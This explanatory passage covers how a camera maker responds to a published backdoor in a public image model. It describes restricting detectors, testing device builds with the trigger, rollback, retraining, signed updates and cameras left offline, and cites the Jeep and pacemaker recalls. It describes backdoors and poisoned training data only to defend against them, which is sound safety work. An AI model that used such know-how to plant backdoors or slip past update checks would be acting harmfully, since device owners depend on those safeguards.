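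Suppose researchers announce that the public image model contains a backdoor and publish the trigger. The camera maker should first restrict the function wherever a failure could injure someone, even before it knows whether its own products are affected. Press cameras whose models derive from the public one should stop counting as a safeguard the same day. For yard cameras, the maker can switch on motion alarms alongside the detector. This settings change takes only a few bytes, but it needs the same signature and version checks as other updates, because an attacker could otherwise send a message that turns detectors off.

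Next, the maker searches its dependency graph for the model's hash and for any models derived from it, and asks the supplier of the doorbell's face module whether that module also derives from the model. The maker keeps components whose parent models are unknown on the list of those possibly affected.

The maker then tests every affected device build with the published trigger, both by showing it to the camera and by feeding in stored images, because the build for one chip may respond when the build for another doesn't. If nobody has published a trigger, the maker can't show that the fault is absent and should treat every model derived from the original as affected.

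Tracing a poisoned dataset takes more work, because the maker has to find out which version the developer used and whether it contained the bad pictures, and perhaps only the developer knows. The maker should also save copies of the affected builds and the cameras' logs before overwriting anything, partly because it may have to report the incident within 24 hours.

A backdoor in the weights leaves the camera's update program intact, so the maker can replace the model over the air. The maker can't rely on this if an attacker has run code on the camera or stolen a signing key. Uptane recommends calling vehicles in for a manual update after a serious key compromise, because it is hard to guarantee a remote update to a compromised controller without trusted hardware.

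### How long a real recall took

The 2015 Jeep recall, which did not involve AI, shows how slow it can be to fix devices in the field. According to Fiat Chrysler's recall report, a security test in January 2014 found that some car radios had an open communications port. In July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the radio's mobile connection to take partial control of a moving Jeep Cherokee, and *Wired* published the story on 21 July. The company arranged for access to be blocked within the mobile network on 23 July and recalled about 1.4 million vehicles the next day. Owners had to install the new software from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

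The recall came 18 months after the test, but blocking the attack took only two days once it became public. A device maker should prepare that kind of quick restriction in advance. A network block wouldn't have helped with the yard cameras, however, because an attacker activates their backdoor by walking in front of the lens.

Updates can also do harm. In August 2017, a year after a public report of security flaws, the US Food and Drug Administration announced new firmware for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, which didn't involve AI either. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, and the agency gave a 0.003% chance that it would completely disable a pacemaker. That would be about 14 patients across all the devices, though the same risk would be trivial for a yard camera.

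### Choosing the replacement

Tzoumas writes that a compromised foundation model "has no patch". The camera maker can still replace the whole file.

| Option | Likely time to first release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tested replacement from another base | Days | The maker has to keep it up to date |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Days | The earlier model may have the same backdoor |
| Retraining from a clean base | Weeks | New tests for every device build |
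| Repair of the current model | Days or weeks | No good way to show that the backdoor has gone |

Rollback works well when a recent change caused the fault, such as a bad batch of fine-tuning pictures. It doesn't help if the public image model had the backdoor from the start, because every earlier version is built on that model. To roll back, the maker has to sign a new manifest that points to the old model and has a higher sequence number, because the camera would reject the old manifest. The maker should roll back only the model and keep later security fixes in the firmware.

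Retraining from a clean base is the best long-term solution. Training a small detector may take less than a day, but the maker also has to check the new base, set the alarm thresholds, test three device builds and run a trial. Those steps could easily take a month. The maker should check that the new base wasn't trained on the same poisoned dataset.

Repairing a backdoored model should be a last resort, since even the better methods can leave part of the backdoor in place. A repaired model might be reasonable in yard cameras for a few weeks, with motion alarms switched on, if no other model fits the chip. The camera maker's obvious choice is the tested replacement it kept ready, which it can use while it retrains its main model.

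### The cameras that stay offline

Suppose the maker sends the replacement model to all 200,000 cameras, but 10% are offline. Even if every other update succeeds, 20,000 cameras still run the backdoored model. Being offline doesn't protect them, because the trigger is something the camera sees. Owners may still rely on these cameras to watch a yard, since a camera can sound a local siren or record to a memory card without a connection.

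Some of these cameras will come back. Suppose 5,000 never connect to the internet, and half of the remaining 15,000 reconnect and update each month. After $t$ months, the number still exposed is

$$5{,}000 + 15{,}000 \times 0.5^{t}$$

That gives 12,500 after one month, 6,875 after three and about 5,230 after six. Waiting longer barely lowers the number, so the maker should write to owners in the first week and offer another way to update. The camera checks the signature on the manifest, so it can accept the file from a memory card or a phone without either having to be trusted. Unsold cameras in shops and warehouses also need the update, which the maker can include in the first setup.

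The maker could have limited the exposure by making approvals expire. If each camera had needed to renew its approval every 90 days, all 20,000 would have switched to motion alarms within three months without receiving any message. But a camera on a remote farm would lose person detection even when nothing was wrong with it, and every camera would need a reliable clock. Expiring approvals seem worthwhile for press cameras, which a factory can connect or service on a schedule, but for yard cameras they would probably annoy more customers than they protected.

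The maker should count a camera as updated only when it returns a signed report with the new model's hash, because a camera can download the update and fail to install it. If 0.5% of the 180,000 connected cameras fail to install it, another 900 are exposed. The maker would then have 179,100 confirmed cameras, 900 to repair and 20,000 that haven't responded. Some of those 20,000 are probably broken or unused, but the maker can't tell which.

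The maker should therefore keep the update available for as long as old cameras might reconnect, which could be ten years. Moran and colleagues point out that devices may need critical fixes even after a company drops a product or goes out of business. A large customer could ask the maker to agree in advance who would take over the server and the signing keys.
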